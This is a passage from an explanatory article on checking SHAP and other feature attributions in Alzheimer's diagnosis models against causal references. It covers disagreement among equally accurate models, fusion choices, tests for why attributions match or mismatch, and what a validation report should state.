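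At a point where the two symmetrical inputs had equal values, a correct explanation would give them equal credit. Four networks ranked the second input above the first, while the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked them the other way around. Averaging the five attributions gave the second input 4.65 and the first 3.90, which suggests a difference where none exists. Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only the statements that all good models agree on. Here, all five networks ranked both symmetrical inputs above the third input, and the third above the irrelevant fourth. The result is a partial order, which researchers can compare with a partial causal reference.

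Five models may still be too few. If 20% of all equally accurate models reversed a pair, five randomly chosen models would agree on that pair about 33% of the time, and ten would agree about 11% of the time.

Attributions can also vary with how a multimodal model combines its modalities. Brima and colleagues kept the design of their scan and clinical networks the same and changed only the fusion method. One version joined the two networks' outputs end to end, and the other used attention to weight the clinical data according to the scan. The two versions scored 0.850 and 0.855 at separating normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They also gave the same diagnoses for three example patients, two correct and one wrong, but their SHAP values for the clinical variables differed.

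This is a useful warning, but three patients are too few to show how large or common the differences are. Retraining alone can also change attributions, so measuring the effect of fusion would require training each version several times.

Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026), in *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, measured stability across tasks instead. They trained four models to diagnose a person's current stage and four to predict the stage four years after the first visit, then compared the models' SHAP rankings. Their main measure was Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for reversed ones. They also compared the top-10 and top-20 feature lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

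The abstract reports correlations of 0.61 to 0.94 between the diagnostic and forecasting models, but the detailed results are 0.91, 0.39, 0.87 and 0.61. The 0.39 correlation is for distinguishing normal cognition from mild impairment, the earliest change and arguably the one where stable explanations matter most. Among the forecasting models, the rankings for normal cognition versus mild impairment and for normal cognition versus Alzheimer's disease had a correlation of -0.14. Guillén and Frias-Martinez attribute this to the weak and varied signals of early disease. They may be right, but ruling out random variation between models would require repeated training on the same task.

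The overlap scores also need to be compared with chance. Two of the diagnostic models used the same 37 features and had Jaccard scores of 0.53 for the top 10 and 0.72 for the top 20. Random lists would score about 0.16 and 0.37. Both scores are above chance, but the top-20 score is higher partly because longer lists overlap more by chance.

Stability also doesn't show that a feature is informative about the disease. Guillén and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that some stable features, such as the version of the form used at a visit, are administrative. Their "genetic" group, which received 15% to 35% of the attribution in the forecasting models, includes fields that record whether an outside project holds a person's genetic data. Based on the biomarker sequence, different measurements should matter at different stages, so the rankings should not always be stable across tasks.

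### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When attributions disagree with a causal reference, the fault can lie in the attribution method, the model, the derivation of the expected attributions or the reference itself. Each possibility calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution method is wrong | Change the model's inputs using the method's own baseline and value function | The output does not change as the attributions imply |
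| The model learned something else | Confirm the dependence by intervention, then train other equally accurate models | The attributions describe this model correctly, but other accurate models fit the reference |
| The derived expectation is wrong | Simulate data from the reference, with realistic noise and missing values, and train the same kind of model | The simulated model also departs from the expectation |
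| The causal reference is wrong | Collect independent evidence, preferably by intervening on the disputed cause | The new evidence contradicts the reference |

Suppose that, in the clinic's reference, tau affects cognition only through loss of brain tissue. The researchers expect a model with an accurate scan to give tau a marginal Shapley value of zero, but tau gets 20% of the attribution. They should first confirm that the patients had tau results, because a missing test can receive phantom attribution. They can then replace the tau values and rerun the model. If the output barely changes, the attribution method is probably at fault.

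If the output does change, the model uses tau, and the next step is to run the simulation, which takes little compute. If the scan measures tissue loss imperfectly, the simulated model may also use tau, as in the noisy version of the chain. If it does, the derived expectation was wrong, and the mismatch is not evidence against the graph.

If the simulated model ignores tau, the researchers can train more models on the real data. Perhaps only some of them use tau, because the tau results happen to identify which hospital treated the patient. If every accurate model uses tau even though the simulation implies that none should, the reference may well be wrong.

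Some evidence suggests that this reference is too simple. *A Quantitative Analysis of Multimodal Biomarkers in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) found that brain shrinkage accounted for part of the association between tau and cognition, but a substantial part remained. Tau may affect cognition in ways that don't involve visible tissue loss, which would add an arrow to the graph. Alternatively, brain volume may be an imperfect measure of the damage. The study is based on associations and left out amyloid, so it can't settle the question. If measurement error was the cause, tau's attribution should shrink with a more precise measure of nerve cell loss.

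A mismatch can have more than one cause. Researchers should not blame the reference by default before running the other tests, or blame the model just because the reference is widely accepted.

### When a match has the wrong cause

An attribution can match the known causal structure because two errors cancel out. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray, but a faulty attribution method highlights the lungs. The heat map agrees with medical knowledge only because it misrepresents the model. Researchers who investigate only mismatches would miss both errors, so they should run the same interventions on the model when the attributions match.

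| Why the attributions might match | Test |
|---|---|
| The order is short, and the match is luck | Calculate the exact chance level and repeat the test on new patients |
| The score favours trivial maps | Score a blank map, an edge detector and an untrained model |
| The attribution method received the causal order | Repeat the analysis with the order reversed or shuffled |
| The method and the model are both wrong | Change the highlighted and unhighlighted inputs separately |
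| A confounder tracks the expected feature | Repeat the comparison within each hospital, scanner or disease type |
| An input helps to define the outcome | Remove that input and retrain the model |
| The reference comes from the training data | Use a reference from different people or from an experiment |
| Almost any feature would have published support | Search for support for randomly chosen features under the same rules |

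Agreement over time needs a similar check. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the weights of the amygdala and hippocampus rise over successive scans in patients with Alzheimer's disease, which they say matches the known course of the disease. Shuffling the order of each patient's scans would show whether the rise depends on disease progression or on how the model treats later positions.

### What a validation report should state

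A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and see which results could have counted against the claim. The report should therefore include:

- The claim in one sentence, and whether it concerns the model, associations among patients or causes.
- The data, the model's accuracy and all the attribution settings.
- The causal reference, the evidence for each part of it, any disputed parts and any overlap with the training data.
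- The expected attributions, how the researchers derived them and whether they did so before seeing the results.
- The score, its exact chance level and the results for trivial comparisons.
- The number of equally accurate models tested, the rule for calling them equally accurate, and how often they agreed with the reference and with one another.
- The interventions that tested whether the attributions were faithful.
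- Every analysis tried, including those that did not match.
- The tests used to explain both matches and mismatches, and the explanations that remain possible.

A good summary for the clinic might state that eight of ten equally accurate models ranked the memory test, scan and spinal-fluid test in the expected order, and that a random order would match one time in six. It might add that the ten models were not independent tests because they shared the same patients, that replacing each modality confirmed the ranking in seven of those eight models, and that nobody had yet repeated the comparison in another group of patients.
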